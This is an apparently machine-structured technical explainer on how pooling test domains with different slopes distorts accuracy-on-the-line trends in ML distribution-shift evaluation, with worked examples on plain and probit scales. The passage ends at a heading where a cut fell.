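# How pooling domains with different slopes yields a misleading aggregate accuracy trend

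## The plot of familiar against shifted accuracy, and what its line is taken to mean

Accuracy-on-the-line is a pattern in the test results of machine-learning models. Researchers take many models trained for the same task and plot how often each is right on data from a different source against how often it is right on familiar data. The points tend to fall close to a single rising straight line. The data from the different source are usually a mixture, such as images from several regions of the world or dozens of wildlife cameras, and the vertical axis then typically shows average accuracy over the whole mixture. Within one region or camera, the trend across the same models may be steeper or flatter than the line, or even slope downward.

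### Training data, test data and domains

Most of the models are classifiers, programs that assign one of a fixed set of labels to an input. For example, a classifier for tissue slides takes a small image patch and returns "tumor" or "no tumor". Developers fit a classifier to labeled examples, called the training data, and then run it on a test set of examples not used in the fitting. Its accuracy is the share of test examples it labels correctly. When the test set comes from the same source as the training data, this share is the model's in-distribution (ID) accuracy. In statistics, a "distribution" is a source that yields certain kinds of example with certain frequencies.

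High in-distribution (ID) accuracy supports a forecast about further data from the same source as the training data. A distribution shift is a difference between that source and the source of the data the model is later used on. For example, a new hospital may stain its slides differently, a camera may be at a new angle, or satellite pictures may come from some years later. Accuracy on such data is shifted accuracy, which the literature calls out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy.

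*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) collects ten datasets with shifts of this kind, and three of them recur throughout the debate over the line. Camelyon17 contains patches of lymph-node tissue from five hospitals; models train on some hospitals and are tested on another. iWildCam contains photos from camera traps, which are fixed cameras triggered by an animal's warmth or movement, and its test photos come from cameras absent from the training data. FMoW contains satellite images of buildings and land in five world regions, with training images from before 2013 and test images from 2016 onward.

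Every example in these datasets belongs to a domain, a part of the data with a common origin or kind, such as one hospital, one camera or one region in one year. Koh and colleagues treat a test set as a mixture of its domains. If P₁, P₂ and so on are the distributions of the separate domains, the test data follow

P = q₁P₁ + q₂P₂ + … + q_D P_D,

where each q is a mixture weight, the share of the test examples that come from that domain. The weights sum to one. Training data have weights of their own, and a domain that is missing from the training data has a training weight of zero.

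### Making the plot

The plot grew out of a replication exercise. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, rebuilt the test sets of two standard image benchmarks: CIFAR-10, which has tiny pictures in ten classes, and the much larger ImageNet. They suspected that a decade of tuning against the same test images had flattered the published scores. They followed the original collection procedures as closely as they could, and every model still did worse on the new images, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. But the ranking of the models hardly changed. On CIFAR-10 a simple formula linked the two scores:

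new accuracy = 1.69 × original accuracy − 72.7%.

The line predicts that a network with 93.5% accuracy on the original test set will reach 85.3% on the new one, and the measured accuracy was 85.2%. Because the slope is greater than one, the best models lost the least accuracy. One would expect the opposite if the later models had merely adapted to the old test images.

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, turned this into a general procedure. They train a set of models on one source, varying the type of model, the amount of training data, the random starting point and other factors. They test each model on held-out data from the training source and on data from the shifted source. They then plot each model as a point, with in-distribution (ID) accuracy on the horizontal axis and shifted accuracy on the vertical.

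They also stretch both axes, because accuracy must stay between 0% and 100% and a straight line can describe it only over a limited range. The CIFAR-10 formula, for example, gives a negative number for a model with an original accuracy below 43%. The probit scale has no upper or lower limit. It replaces an accuracy p by the point on the standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1) that has a fraction p of the curve's area to its left. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84.1% becomes 1, 97.7% becomes 2, and 15.9% becomes −1. Equal steps on this scale are unequal steps in percentage points. A model gains 34 points from 0 to 1 and fewer than 14 from 1 to 2, though the second step removes about six-sevenths of its remaining errors. Miller and colleagues also had an empirical reason for the change of scale, which brought their points much closer to a straight line.

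Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, who reused many of the same models, published the fitted lines. For CIFAR-10.1, the rebuilt CIFAR-10 test set, the probit of shifted accuracy is 0.842 times the probit of ID accuracy, minus 0.216. Converted back to percentages, the line gives:

| ID accuracy | Its probit | Probit on the line | Shifted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | −0.216 | 41% |
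| 84.1% | 1 | 0.626 | 73% |
| 97.7% | 2 | 1.468 | 93% |

The slope for this shift is above one in percentage points but below one in probits, so a slope is hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the axes.

### Where the line holds and where it fails

Miller and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models and ran about 100,000 evaluations, including evaluations of models partway through training. The models ranged from large neural networks to much older methods such as random forests and nearest-neighbor classifiers, which label an image by the training images most similar to it. The researchers measured the fit of each line by R², the share of the variation in shifted accuracy that the line explains. An R² of 1 means that every point lies on the line.

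| Shift | R² on the probit scale | Models |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.1 | 0.995 | 1,060 |
| ImageNet to ImageNet-V2 (the rebuilt test set) | 0.996 | 219 |
| FMoW, earlier to later satellite images | 0.984 | 162 |
| iWildCam, new cameras, pretrained models | 0.881 | 66 |
| iWildCam, new cameras, models trained from scratch | 0.536 | 63 |

Pretrained models are first trained on another large dataset, here ImageNet. On CIFAR-10 and FMoW, they fell on the same line as the other models. On iWildCam they formed a separate line, so a single line through all the iWildCam models fits less well. Baek and colleagues evaluated the whole collection together, reported an R² of 0.738, and counted iWildCam among the datasets where the linear trend does not hold.

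On CIFAR-10, Miller and colleagues changed model size and training settings, stopped training early, and cut the training set to as little as 1% of its size. Each change moved models up or down the same line.

Two of the vertical axes do not show plain accuracy over the whole test set. For FMoW, Miller and colleagues plot accuracy in the worst-performing region, generally Africa, although they also used the average over all images. For iWildCam, they plot the macro F1 score. This combines, for each species, the share of its photos the model finds with how often the model is right when it names that species, and then averages over species so that rare animals count as much as common ones. The clean fits for these two datasets are therefore weaker evidence about accuracy over a whole mixed test set than they look.

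Camelyon17 is the most extreme exception. Models with 95% ID accuracy scored from about 50%, which is what guessing would give, to 95% on the new hospital. The spread remained after averaging each type of model over ten training runs, and strong data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images) only reduced it. Baek and colleagues reported an R² of 0.263. The spread may be partly due to the 85,054 test patches coming from only ten slides, which makes many of them near-duplicates. Miller and colleagues imitated this with CIFAR-10 images and found that a test set made of altered copies of a few originals greatly increased the spread.

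Adding plain Gaussian noise to the CIFAR-10 test images also broke the linear trend, with R² falling to 0.44. When the noise had the same statistical structure as the images, R² was 0.93. This contrast fits the simple theoretical model that Miller and colleagues propose. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues later found in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy data combined with many irrelevant features can also destroy the trend, and that larger datasets do not restore it and may make the problem worse.

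### Two readings of a rising line

The line is taken to mean that better ID accuracy brings better shifted accuracy. Miller and colleagues wrote that if the line holds for the shifts that matter, choosing a model for shifted data only requires picking the one with the best ID accuracy. In that case, anyone who proposes a training method for robustness should show that it produces models above the line, since ordinary progress already moves models along it. They also said that researchers should not work only on ID accuracy.

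Wenzel, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues (2022) gave the same advice on weaker evidence. In *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*, they adapted more than 31,000 pretrained networks to new tasks and tested them on 172 pairs of familiar and shifted datasets. Only some of the pairs showed a clear rising line. On others the points formed a vertical column (equal ID accuracy, very different shifted accuracy), a flat row near zero, or a shapeless cloud. They saw no falling trend, and concluded that maximizing ID accuracy was still a good strategy. For the columns and clouds, this only means that the strategy does no harm, because high ID accuracy there does not identify the model that does better on the shifted data.

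*DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026), a software library for testing models when the relationship between labels and data source changes, still calls the heuristic useful for model selection. In its own experiment, which had only five training runs, familiar and shifted worst-group accuracy (accuracy in the group where the model does worst) were not strongly correlated.

The second reading concerns what models learn. Suppose that in the training photos one animal nearly always stands on grass and another on sand. The background is then a shortcut feature, because it predicts the label in the training data but fails or misleads wherever the animals have changed places. Its link to the label is called a spurious correlation. A model that relies on it gains ID accuracy and loses shifted accuracy, so if models differed mainly in how much they relied on backgrounds, the points would fall from left to right.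 On most benchmarks they rise. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that many researchers have taken this as evidence that harmful spurious correlations are uncommon in practice. Wenzel and colleagues drew a similar conclusion from their own plots, where they saw no sign of accurate models overfitting to features that do not carry over to shifted data.

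A rising line shows only a net result, so the inference is weaker than it seems. Models can rely more and more on a shortcut and still produce a rising line if their gains from reliable features outweigh the harm from the shortcut.

*ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Oh and colleagues, 2022) also directly challenges the claim that falling trends do not occur. The researchers went back to Camelyon17 with ten pretrained networks and retrained only the last layer of each, for between one and ten passes through the data. Within nearly every network, the versions with higher ID accuracy had lower shifted accuracy, although the differences in ID accuracy were small and some of the patterns showed only on enlarged plots. The choice of models can hide this decline. When the researchers plotted all ten networks together and kept only the versions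 trained for ten passes, the falling trends vanished and a vertical column remained, as Wenzel and colleagues had reported. They also found falling trends, to varying extents, on four of five further datasets.

### One line, many domains

The make-up of the test data can also hide differences between domains. Koh and colleagues give an example in which accuracy on the FMoW satellite images is 55.3% for the Americas and 32.8% for Africa. A single figure for the whole test set would lie between these, depending on how many images each region contributes. The iWildCam test set has 42,791 photos from 48 cameras. A line fitted to results for all the photos together describes how overall accuracy changes from weaker models to stronger ones, but not how accuracy changes at each camera. The line could still rise if the stronger models did worse at a small enough group of cameras.

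The line remains common as of 2026. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) found it on most of the leading benchmarks they audited. Researchers disagree about what it means. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues attribute it to test sets that lack the shifts that would expose a reliance on shortcuts, while Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues argue that it is often an artifact of pooling unlike examples.

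## The arithmetic of pooling on the plain accuracy scale

Pooled accuracy is the average of the domain accuracies, weighted by each domain's share of the mixture. On the plain percentage scale, the slope of the pooled trend is therefore the same weighted average of the domain slopes, so the pooled trend can rise even when accuracy falls in some domains.

### From counts to slopes

Suppose a test set has n examples, of which n_d come from domain d. A model labels c_d of the domain's examples correctly, so its accuracy there is y_d = c_d / n_d. Its pooled accuracy Y is the number of correct labels in all domains divided by n. Since c_d equals n_d × y_d,

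Y = (n₁y₁ + n₂y₂ + … + n_D y_D) / n = q₁y₁ + q₂y₂ + … + q_D y_D,

where q_d = n_d / n is the mixture weight of domain d. The formula is exact for every model. It also holds for other fixed weights, such as those of an average that counts every region equally. It does not hold for the two special measures that Miller and colleagues put on some of their vertical axes. Accuracy in the worst region is a minimum, and the macro F1 score of a whole test set is generally not an average of the scores at its cameras.

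Now let x be a model's ID accuracy, and suppose that each domain has a straight trend, y_d = a_d + b_d x. The slope b_d is the number of points of domain accuracy that go with one more point of ID accuracy. Putting these lines into the formula for Y gives

Y = (q₁a₁ + … + q_D a_D) + (q₁b₁ + … + q_D b_D) x.

The pooled trend is again a straight line. Its intercept is the weighted average of the domain intercepts, and its slope is the weighted average of the domain slopes.

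Real points scatter around their lines, and researchers usually fit the lines by least squares, which picks the line with the smallest sum of squared vertical distances to the points. The averaging rule is exact for these fits too. If the models have ID accuracies x₁, x₂ and so on with mean x̄, the least-squares slope in a domain is

b_d = sum of (xᵢ − x̄) yᵢ / sum of (xᵢ − x̄)²,

where the sums run over the models and yᵢ is model i's accuracy in the domain. A model has only one ID accuracy, whichever domain supplies the vertical value. The bottom of the fraction is therefore the same for every domain, and so is the factor (xᵢ − x̄) that multiplies each model's result. Replacing each yᵢ by a weighted average over domains thus replaces the slope by the same weighted average of slopes. The intercept follows, because it equals the mean of the vertical values minus the slope times x̄.

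The domain points need not lie near a line for this to work. Take three models and two equally large domains with bent trends:

| ID accuracy | Bent domain 1 | Bent domain 2 | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 60% | 58% | 59% |
| 80% | 70% | 51% | 60.5% |
| 90% | 74% | 50% | 62% |
| Least-squares slope | 0.7 | −0.4 | 0.15 |

The pooled slope is halfway between 0.7 and −0.4. The pooled points lie exactly on a straight line because the two domains' bends cancel.

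### Why shared horizontal values matter

The averaging rule needs every model to have a result in every domain, with the same weights for all models. It breaks down if, for example, the weaker models were tested mostly on one hospital's slides and the stronger ones mostly on another's. Alipourfard, Fennell and Lerman (2018), in *Can you Trust the Trend?*, give the general formula in their work on trends in social data. If the share of each group in the data may change with x, the slope of the overall trend at x has two parts:

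overall slope = sum of q_d(x) × (slope in group d) + sum of (rate of change of q_d(x)) × (level in group d).

The first sum is the weighted average of the group slopes. The second comes from the changing make-up of the data, and it can produce an overall trend even if the trend within every group is flat. When all models use the same test set, the weights do not depend on x and the second sum is zero.

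Economists came across the same condition when they added up firms or households. Pesaran, Kumar and Pierse (1989), in *Econometric Analysis of Aggregation in the Context of Linear Prediction Models*, count aggregation as valid if all units have equal coefficients or if the composition of the explanatory variable across the units is stable. Domains usually fail the first test because their slopes differ, but they always pass the second because they all have the same horizontal values.

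*Structure, Association, and Decision Value* (2026) shows what can happen when groups do not share the same horizontal values. It uses African-language versions of a task in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. The researchers wanted to predict which examples are difficult from statistics of the model's internal representations. Differences between languages accounted for 76% of the variance in one statistic, angular dispersion. Its pooled correlation with an outcome measure was 0.296, but this fell to 0.061 after the researchers controlled for language. For another statistic, effective rank, the pooled correlation with a related outcome was 0.050 and the within-language estimate was −0.027. These values are small, but if the weights were fixed and the groups shared horizontal values, the pooled correlation could not have the opposite sign to the average within-group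 correlation.

### Two domains that pull in opposite directions

Suppose a test set contains two domains, and x is a model's ID accuracy. Accuracy rises with x in domain A, where it is 0.9x, and falls in domain C, where it is 1.11 − 0.6x. The table gives the accuracy of three models, with ID accuracies of 70%, 80% and 90%, in each domain alone and in three mixtures.

| Share of C in the test set | Trend | Model at 70% | Model at 80% | Model at 90% |
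|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (A alone) | 0.9x | 63% | 72% | 81% |
| 20% | 0.222 + 0.6x | 64.2% | 70.2% | 76.2% |
| 60% | 0.666 | 66.6% | 66.6% | 66.6% |
| 80% | 0.888 − 0.3x | 67.8% | 64.8% | 61.8% |
| 100% (C alone) | 1.11 − 0.6x | 69% | 63% | 57% |

The models and their behavior in each domain are the same in every row. Only the share of C changes, and the pooled trend goes from rising to flat to falling.

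When C makes up 20% of the test set, the pool contains a masked reversal, since accuracy falls in C while pooled accuracy rises. In a test set of 10,000 photos, with 8,000 from A and 2,000 from C, the strongest model correctly labels 1,440 more photos from A than the weakest model does, and 240 fewer from C. The net gain is 1,200 photos, so pooled accuracy rises by 12 percentage points. Someone who uses the strongest model only in C gets accuracy 12 points lower than with the weakest model.

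Each mixture's pooled points lie exactly on a line, so R² is 1 for the rising and falling mixtures and undefined for the flat one, whose accuracy does not vary. A perfect fit is therefore no evidence that the domains have similar trends, or even trends in the same direction.

The three pooled points do not determine the domain lines either. Suppose that 80% of the test set came from a domain with accuracy 0.29 + 0.5x and 20% from one with accuracy x − 0.05. The three models would score 64%, 69% and 74% on the first domain and 65%, 75% and 85% on the second. Their pooled accuracies would be 64.2%, 70.2% and 76.2%, the same as with A and C, but better models would now do better in both domains.

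Psychologists have a similar problem with curves averaged over people. Erdfelder, Quevedo Pütter and Schnuerch (2024), in *On aggregation invariance of multinomial processing tree models*, trace the debate about it to the 1950s. *On the time course of short-term forgetting*, a study of memory in the sense of balance, offers an example. The researchers compared two formulas for how memory fades: an exponential curve and a power curve, which drops quickly and then levels off. For individuals, the power curve's typical error was on average 31% larger. When the researchers fitted a single curve to all 921 data points, the difference was negligible. An average of exponential curves with different rates is not itself exponential, so in that case the shape of the combined curve can at least raise suspicion. Straight lines average to a straight line, which removes even that warning on the plain accuracy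 scale. (On the probit scale, the average of straight domain trends generally bends.)

### The sign-flip weight

The mixture at which the pool turns from rising to falling follows from the averaging rule. If q is the share of C, the pooled slope is

0.9 (1 − q) − 0.6q = 0.9 − 1.5q.

Each additional 10 percentage points of C lowers the slope by 0.15. The slope is zero when q = 0.9 / 1.5 = 60%, which is the sign-flip weight of domain C. In general, if the rising domain has slope r and the falling one has slope −s, the sign-flip weight is

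q* = r / (r + s).

With more than two domains, the formula still holds if r is the average slope of the rising domains and −s is the average slope of the falling ones, both weighted by the domains' shares of the mixture. Then q* is the total share of falling domains at which the pooled trend becomes flat, as long as the proportions within each group stay the same. The intercepts do not appear in the formula, so a domain where all models do badly contributes no more to the pooled slope than an easy one of the same size and slope.

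Against a rising slope of 0.9, the sign-flip weight depends on the steepness of the fall as follows:

| Slope of the falling domain | Sign-flip weight |
|---|---|
| −0.1 | 90% |
| −0.3 | 75% |
| −0.6 | 60% |
| −0.9 | 50% |
| −1.8 | 33% |

A falling domain must therefore make up a large part of the test set, or fall very steeply, to reverse the pooled trend. Its steepness is limited because accuracy must stay between 0% and 100%. Over ID accuracies from 70% to 90%, the steepest possible straight fall is from 100% to 0%, a slope of −5, which gives a sign-flip weight of 0.9 / 5.9, or about 15%. With these numbers, a domain that supplies less than 15% of the examples cannot reverse the pooled trend, even if the weakest model labels all of its examples correctly and the strongest none. A rising pooled line is thus almost no evidence against reversals in small domains. A domain's share of the test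 set often depends on how the data were collected, and a domain that is small there may be large where someone uses the model.

### Why the pool can look tidier than any of its parts

So far the domain points have lain on smooth trends. In practice, a model's accuracy in a single domain also scatters around the trend. In a domain of 50 photos, one photo changes accuracy by 2 percentage points, and a model may happen to do well on a particular camera's angle. These deviations often differ from domain to domain, and averaging over many domains removes most of them.

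Consider a test set with 20 domains of equal size. In 15 of them the slope is 0.8, and in the other five it is −0.4. The ID accuracies of the models have a standard deviation of 5 points, and in each domain the models scatter around the domain's line with a standard deviation of 5 points. The scatter in one domain is independent of the scatter in the others. For a line with slope b, the expected R² is

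R² = b² × (ID spread)² / [b² × (ID spread)² + (scatter)²].

R² is 16 / (16 + 25) = 0.39 for a rising domain and 4 / (4 + 25) = 0.14 for a falling one. The pooled slope is 0.75 × 0.8 − 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.5. Averaging 20 independent errors divides their variance by 20, from 25 to 1.25, so the pooled R² is 6.25 / (6.25 + 1.25) = 0.83. The pooled points lie much closer to their line than those of any single domain, even though accuracy falls in a quarter of the domains.

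Pooling more domains makes the aggregate trend look cleaner. With the same slopes in the same proportions, the pooled R² is 0.50 for four domains and 0.96 for a hundred. The pooled slope also becomes more precise. With 100 models, the standard error of the slope is about 0.1 in a single domain and 0.022 in the pool of 20 domains. A 95% confidence interval for the pooled slope would run from about 0.46 to 0.54, which contains neither of the domains' two actual slopes.

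Unequal weights weaken the effect. If the scatter is independent across domains and equal in size, the variance of the pooled scatter is the variance of one domain's scatter times the sum of the squared weights. Suppose one of the 15 rising domains supplies half the examples and the other 19 domains share the rest equally. The sum of squared weights is then 0.263, about the same as for four equally weighted domains. The pooled R² falls to 0.61, even though the pooled slope steepens to 0.64.

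Opposing slopes can also nearly cancel when domains are pooled. With 8 rising and 12 falling domains of equal size, the pooled slope is 0.08 and the pooled R² is 0.11, lower than the R² in any single domain.

### When the scatter does not average out

Averaging does not remove scatter that the domains share. For example, two models with the same ID accuracy may differ in how well they handle blur. If blurred photos occur at every camera, the model that handles blur better will lie above the line at every camera, and its advantage will remain in the pooled figure. *Error Components in Grouped Data* argues, for economic data, that members of a group usually share unobserved characteristics, and that it is therefore inappropriate to assume their errors are independent. Here the members are one model's results in the various domains, and they share that model.

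If the errors in any two domains have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the pooled scatter for D equal domains is

(scatter in one domain)² × [ρ + (1 − ρ) / D].

The example with 15 rising and five falling domains then gives:

| Correlation of scatter between domains | Pooled R² |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.83 |
| 0.2 | 0.51 |
| 0.5 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 0.20 |

Even a modest correlation in scatter between domains makes the pooled trend much less tidy. At a correlation of 0.2, R² would not exceed 0.56 however many domains the test set had. If the scatter is entirely shared, the pooled trend is less tidy than the trends in the rising domains, because its slope is lower and its scatter is the same. Pretraining may be one such shared influence on iWildCam, where Miller and colleagues found that pretrained models fell on a separate line.

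Welsch and Kuh (1974), in *The Variances of Regression Coefficient Estimates Using Aggregate Data*, reached a matching result for economic totals, in a model where the coefficients of individual firms or people vary at random. The variance of the slope estimated from the totals shrinks toward zero as units are added, under three conditions. Each unit's random variation must be related to that of only a limited number of others, the units' explanatory variables must tend to move together (in accuracy plots they do so perfectly), and no unit may remain a large part of the total. Welsch and Kuh doubted that economic data often meet the last condition well, since a few firms or households tend to be much larger than the rest.

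### Robinson's ecological correlations

Sociologists had already found that averages can look tidier than data on individuals. Robinson (1950), in *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals*, distinguished correlations between properties of persons from ecological correlations, which are between properties of groups, such as the percentages of two kinds of people in each state. Many studies had used ecological correlations to draw conclusions about individuals because data on individuals were not available.

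Robinson compared the two with figures from the 1930 United States census for the 97 million people aged ten and over:

| Correlation with illiteracy | Persons | 48 states | 9 census divisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being Black | 0.203 | 0.773 | 0.946 |
| Being foreign-born | 0.118 | −0.526 | −0.619 |

Both ecological correlations became stronger as the areas became larger. Robinson attributed this to two opposing effects of merging areas. Larger areas are more mixed inside, which raises the average correlation within them and by itself would lower the ecological correlation. But people within an area also resemble one another less, which raises the ecological correlation, and this effect is considerably stronger. *Bats, bugs, and babies* (2025), a critique of a study based on county data, gives an invented example in which the correlation is 0.998 between group averages and −0.072 between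 individuals.

Pooled accuracy plots resemble the ecological case because each point is an average over many domains. Suppose the domains in the 20-domain example are equally difficult on average. The correlation is 0.41 when each model's result in each domain is plotted separately and 0.91 when each model has one pooled point. The slope is 0.5 in both plots.

Abel and Waugh (1966), in *Relationships Between Group Averages and Individual Observations*, found almost the same pattern in data on the income and food consumption of 80 low-income families. An extra dollar of monthly income went with about 10.5 cents more food per week, and the squared correlation was 0.24. They then fitted a line to the averages of seven income groups, weighted by group size. The slope was still 0.105, but the squared correlation rose to 0.75. Averaging within income groups removed much of the variation in food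 consumption and left the variation in income nearly intact. Pooling domains likewise shrinks the vertical scatter and leaves the horizontal values unchanged.

When Abel and Waugh grouped the same families by size instead, the slope rose to 0.15 and the squared correlation to 0.97. Larger families received more public assistance and also ate more, so the averages combined the effects of income and family size. In Robinson's figures for the foreign-born, the correlation even changes from positive to negative, which can happen if immigrants settle mainly in areas where most people can read. In both cases the groups differ in their horizontal values, so averaging can change the slope itself. In an accuracy plot, all domains have the same horizontal values, so the least-squares slope of the pool always lies between the lowest and the highest domain slope.

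## Pooling on the probit scale

The averaging rule for slopes does not hold on the probit scale, which researchers use for most published lines. They pool by counting correct answers, which averages percentages, and then convert the result to a probit. Because of this order, the pooled trend can be flatter than the trend in every domain. It can also rise among weak models and fall among strong ones, even if every domain follows a straight line.

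### The pooled slope at a point

Let z be the probit of a model's ID accuracy. The function Φ turns a probit back into an accuracy, and φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z. Suppose domain d has a straight trend on the probit scale, with intercept a_d and slope b_d. A model's accuracy in the domain is then

y_d = Φ(a_d + b_d z),

and its pooled accuracy Y is still the average of the y_d, weighted by q_d. The height of the bell curve gives the rate at which accuracy changes per probit, so a small step in z changes y_d at the rate b_d φ(a_d + b_d z). It changes Y at the weighted average of these rates. To express the change in Y in probits, one divides by the height of the curve at the probit of Y. With the abbreviation

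I(p) = φ(Φ⁻¹(p)),

which is the height of the bell curve at the probit of accuracy p, the result is

pooled slope at z = [q₁b₁I(y₁) + q₂b₂I(y₂) + … + q_D b_D I(y_D)] / I(Y).

The standard normal CDF, I(p), converts probits into accuracy. A step of 0.1 probits changes accuracy by about 4 percentage points near 50% accuracy, but by only about 0.27 points near 99%.

| Accuracy p | 50% | 80% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
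|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I(p) | 0.399 | 0.280 | 0.175 | 0.103 | 0.027 |

I is symmetric around 50%, so it is also 0.027 at 1%. Since I(Y) is always positive, the sign of the sum in the numerator determines whether the pool rises or falls. That sum is the rate of change of plain pooled accuracy, so the pool moves in the same direction on both scales.

### Differences in level flatten the pool

The function I is concave, meaning that its graph bends downward everywhere, because its slope at p is −Φ⁻¹(p), which falls as p rises. *Explicit convergence bounds for Metropolis Markov chains* (2022) also notes the concavity of this function, which is known as the isoperimetric profile of the normal distribution.

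Because I is concave, Jensen's inequality implies that the weighted average of the I(y_d) is at most I(Y). If all domains share one positive slope b, the pooled slope is b times the ratio of this average to I(Y), so it is at most b. It equals b only when all domains have the same accuracy.

Take two domains of equal size, both with slope 1, one with intercept +1 and the other with intercept −1:

| ID probit | ID accuracy | Easy half | Hard half | Pooled accuracy | Pooled probit | Pooled slope |
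|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 84.1% | 15.9% | 50% | 0 | 0.61 |
| 1 | 84.1% | 97.7% | 50% | 73.9% | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 97.7% | 99.9% | 84.1% | 92.0% | 1.41 | 0.83 |

The pooled trend has a lower slope than either half at every accuracy level. Its slope rises toward 1 as the easy half approaches 100% and nearly all remaining gains come from the hard half. This curvature is hard to see, because a straight line fitted to five models evenly spaced between ID probits 0 and 2 has a slope of 0.70 and an R² of 0.997, as good as the best published fits. A reader of that plot would conclude that a one-probit gain on ID data corresponds to a 0.7-probit gain on shifted data, but within each half it corresponds to a full probit.

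The flattening is small when the domains' accuracy levels are close together. If two equally large domains shared a slope and had the FMoW accuracies that Koh and colleagues report for the Americas and Africa, the pooled slope would be only about 4% lower than the shared one.

### Nearly solved domains hardly count

When domains differ in slope, each domain's influence on the pooled slope is proportional to q_d I(y_d). A domain at 50% accuracy counts 15 times as much as a domain of the same size at 99%. Domains where nearly every model fails count just as little.

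Pooling can therefore hide a large relative decline in one domain. Suppose one model gets 99.5% in a domain that makes up a fifth of the test set and 60% on the rest, and a stronger model gets 98% and 70%. The stronger model makes four times as many errors in the small domain, and its loss there in probits is nearly twice its gain elsewhere. Yet pooled accuracy rises from 67.9% to 75.6%, because the extra errors in the small domain amount to only 0.3% of all test images.

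### A trend that changes direction

The influence of each domain also changes as models improve. Consider two equally large domains with straight trends, a rising one with probit 0.5 + z and a falling one with probit 1.5 − 0.5z:

| ID accuracy | Rising domain | Falling domain | Pooled accuracy | Pooled slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 69.1% | 93.3% | 81.2% | 0.53 |
| 84.1% | 93.3% | 84.1% | 88.7% | 0.02 |
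| 97.7% | 99.4% | 69.1% | 84.3% | −0.33 |

For weak models, accuracy on the rising domain is closer to 50%, so that domain largely determines the pooled trend. Strong models nearly solve the rising domain, so the falling domain largely determines the trend instead. Pooled accuracy would therefore rise across a set of models with ID accuracies between 50% and 80% and fall across a set between 90% and 98%, although neither domain's trend changes.

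The sign-flip weight is therefore no longer a single number. If the rising domain has slope r and accuracy y_A, and the falling domain has slope −s and accuracy y_C, the pool is flat when the falling domain's share is

q* = r I(y_A) / [r I(y_A) + s I(y_C)].

When r and s are equal, q* is 69% if the rising domain is at 50% accuracy and the falling domain is at 90%, and 31% if the accuracies are swapped.

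Trends within real domains can also be curved. In *Accuracy on the Curve*, Liang, Mao and colleagues (2023) trained 500 image classifiers on each of six datasets, each with a majority group and a minority group. In their standard setting, the majority group made up 90% of the ID test data and half of the shifted test data. Three of the datasets contained a spurious correlation; in one, most training photos of cats were taken indoors and most photos of dogs outdoors. On these three, the plot of minority against majority accuracy was curved, even on the probit scale. On the other three, the probit scale made it straight.

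Liang and colleagues also report that, with spurious correlations, the relation between overall and minority accuracy changes sign at some point. Pooling can hide the negative part. Suppose the minority makes up 10% of the ID data and 50% of the shifted data, and its accuracy falls by half a point for every point gained on the majority. ID accuracy then rises by 0.9 − 0.05 = 0.85 points and shifted accuracy by 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25. Shifted accuracy falls only when the minority loses more than the majority gains.

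### A model of image difficulty

Recht and colleagues proposed a model that produces exactly straight lines on the probit scale. They assume that each image has a difficulty τ, each classifier has a skill s, and the classifier labels the image correctly with probability Φ(s − τ). A classifier whose skill equals the image's difficulty is right half the time, and one with a unit more skill is right 84.1% of the time. They also assume that difficulties within a test set are normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ.

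The classifier's accuracy is the average of Φ(s − τ) over the images. Φ(s − τ) is the chance that a random number ε from the standard normal distribution is below s − τ, which is the same as the chance that ε + τ is below s. The sum ε + τ is also normally distributed, with mean μ and variance σ² + 1. Therefore

accuracy = Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1)),

and the probit of accuracy is (s − μ) / √(σ² + 1), a straight-line function of skill. Now take an original test set with mean μ₁ and spread σ₁ and a new one with μ₂ and σ₂. Solving the first set's equation for s and substituting it into the second gives

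new probit = u × original probit + v,

with u = √(σ₁² + 1) / √(σ₂² + 1) and v = (μ₁ − μ₂) / √(σ₂² + 1).

The slope u depends only on the spreads of difficulty. It is below one if difficulty varies more among the new images than among the original ones. Raising the mean difficulty of the new images lowers the line without changing its slope. For example, the model yields the line that Baek and colleagues fitted for CIFAR-10.1 if the original difficulties have a standard deviation of 1 and the new ones have a standard deviation of about 1.35 and a mean about 0.36 higher.

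Mixing easy and hard domains is one way to widen the spread. Suppose a test set has many domains, all with slope b, and their intercepts follow a normal distribution with mean a and standard deviation t. A domain's accuracy is the chance that ε is below its intercept plus bz. Adding the two sources of variation as before gives

pooled accuracy = Φ((a + bz) / √(1 + t²)).

The pooled trend is exactly straight, with slope b / √(1 + t²). The table gives the factor 1 / √(1 + t²) for several values of t, along with the accuracies of the middle 68% of domains at the point where a domain with the average intercept has 50% accuracy.

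| Spread t of the intercepts | Middle 68% of domains | Pooled slope as a share of b |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 40% to 60% | 0.97 |
| 0.5 | 31% to 69% | 0.89 |
| 1 | 16% to 84% | 0.71 |
| 2 | 2% to 98% | 0.45 |

A spread of 0.64 would turn a common slope of 1 into 0.842, the slope of the CIFAR-10.1 line. A slope below one therefore need not be the slope of any domain, though this does not show that CIFAR-10.1 is such a mixture. The ID test set may also be a mixture. In the difficulty model, a wider spread in the ID test set makes the line steeper, so two equally varied test sets could produce a slope of one.

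### Non-collapsibility

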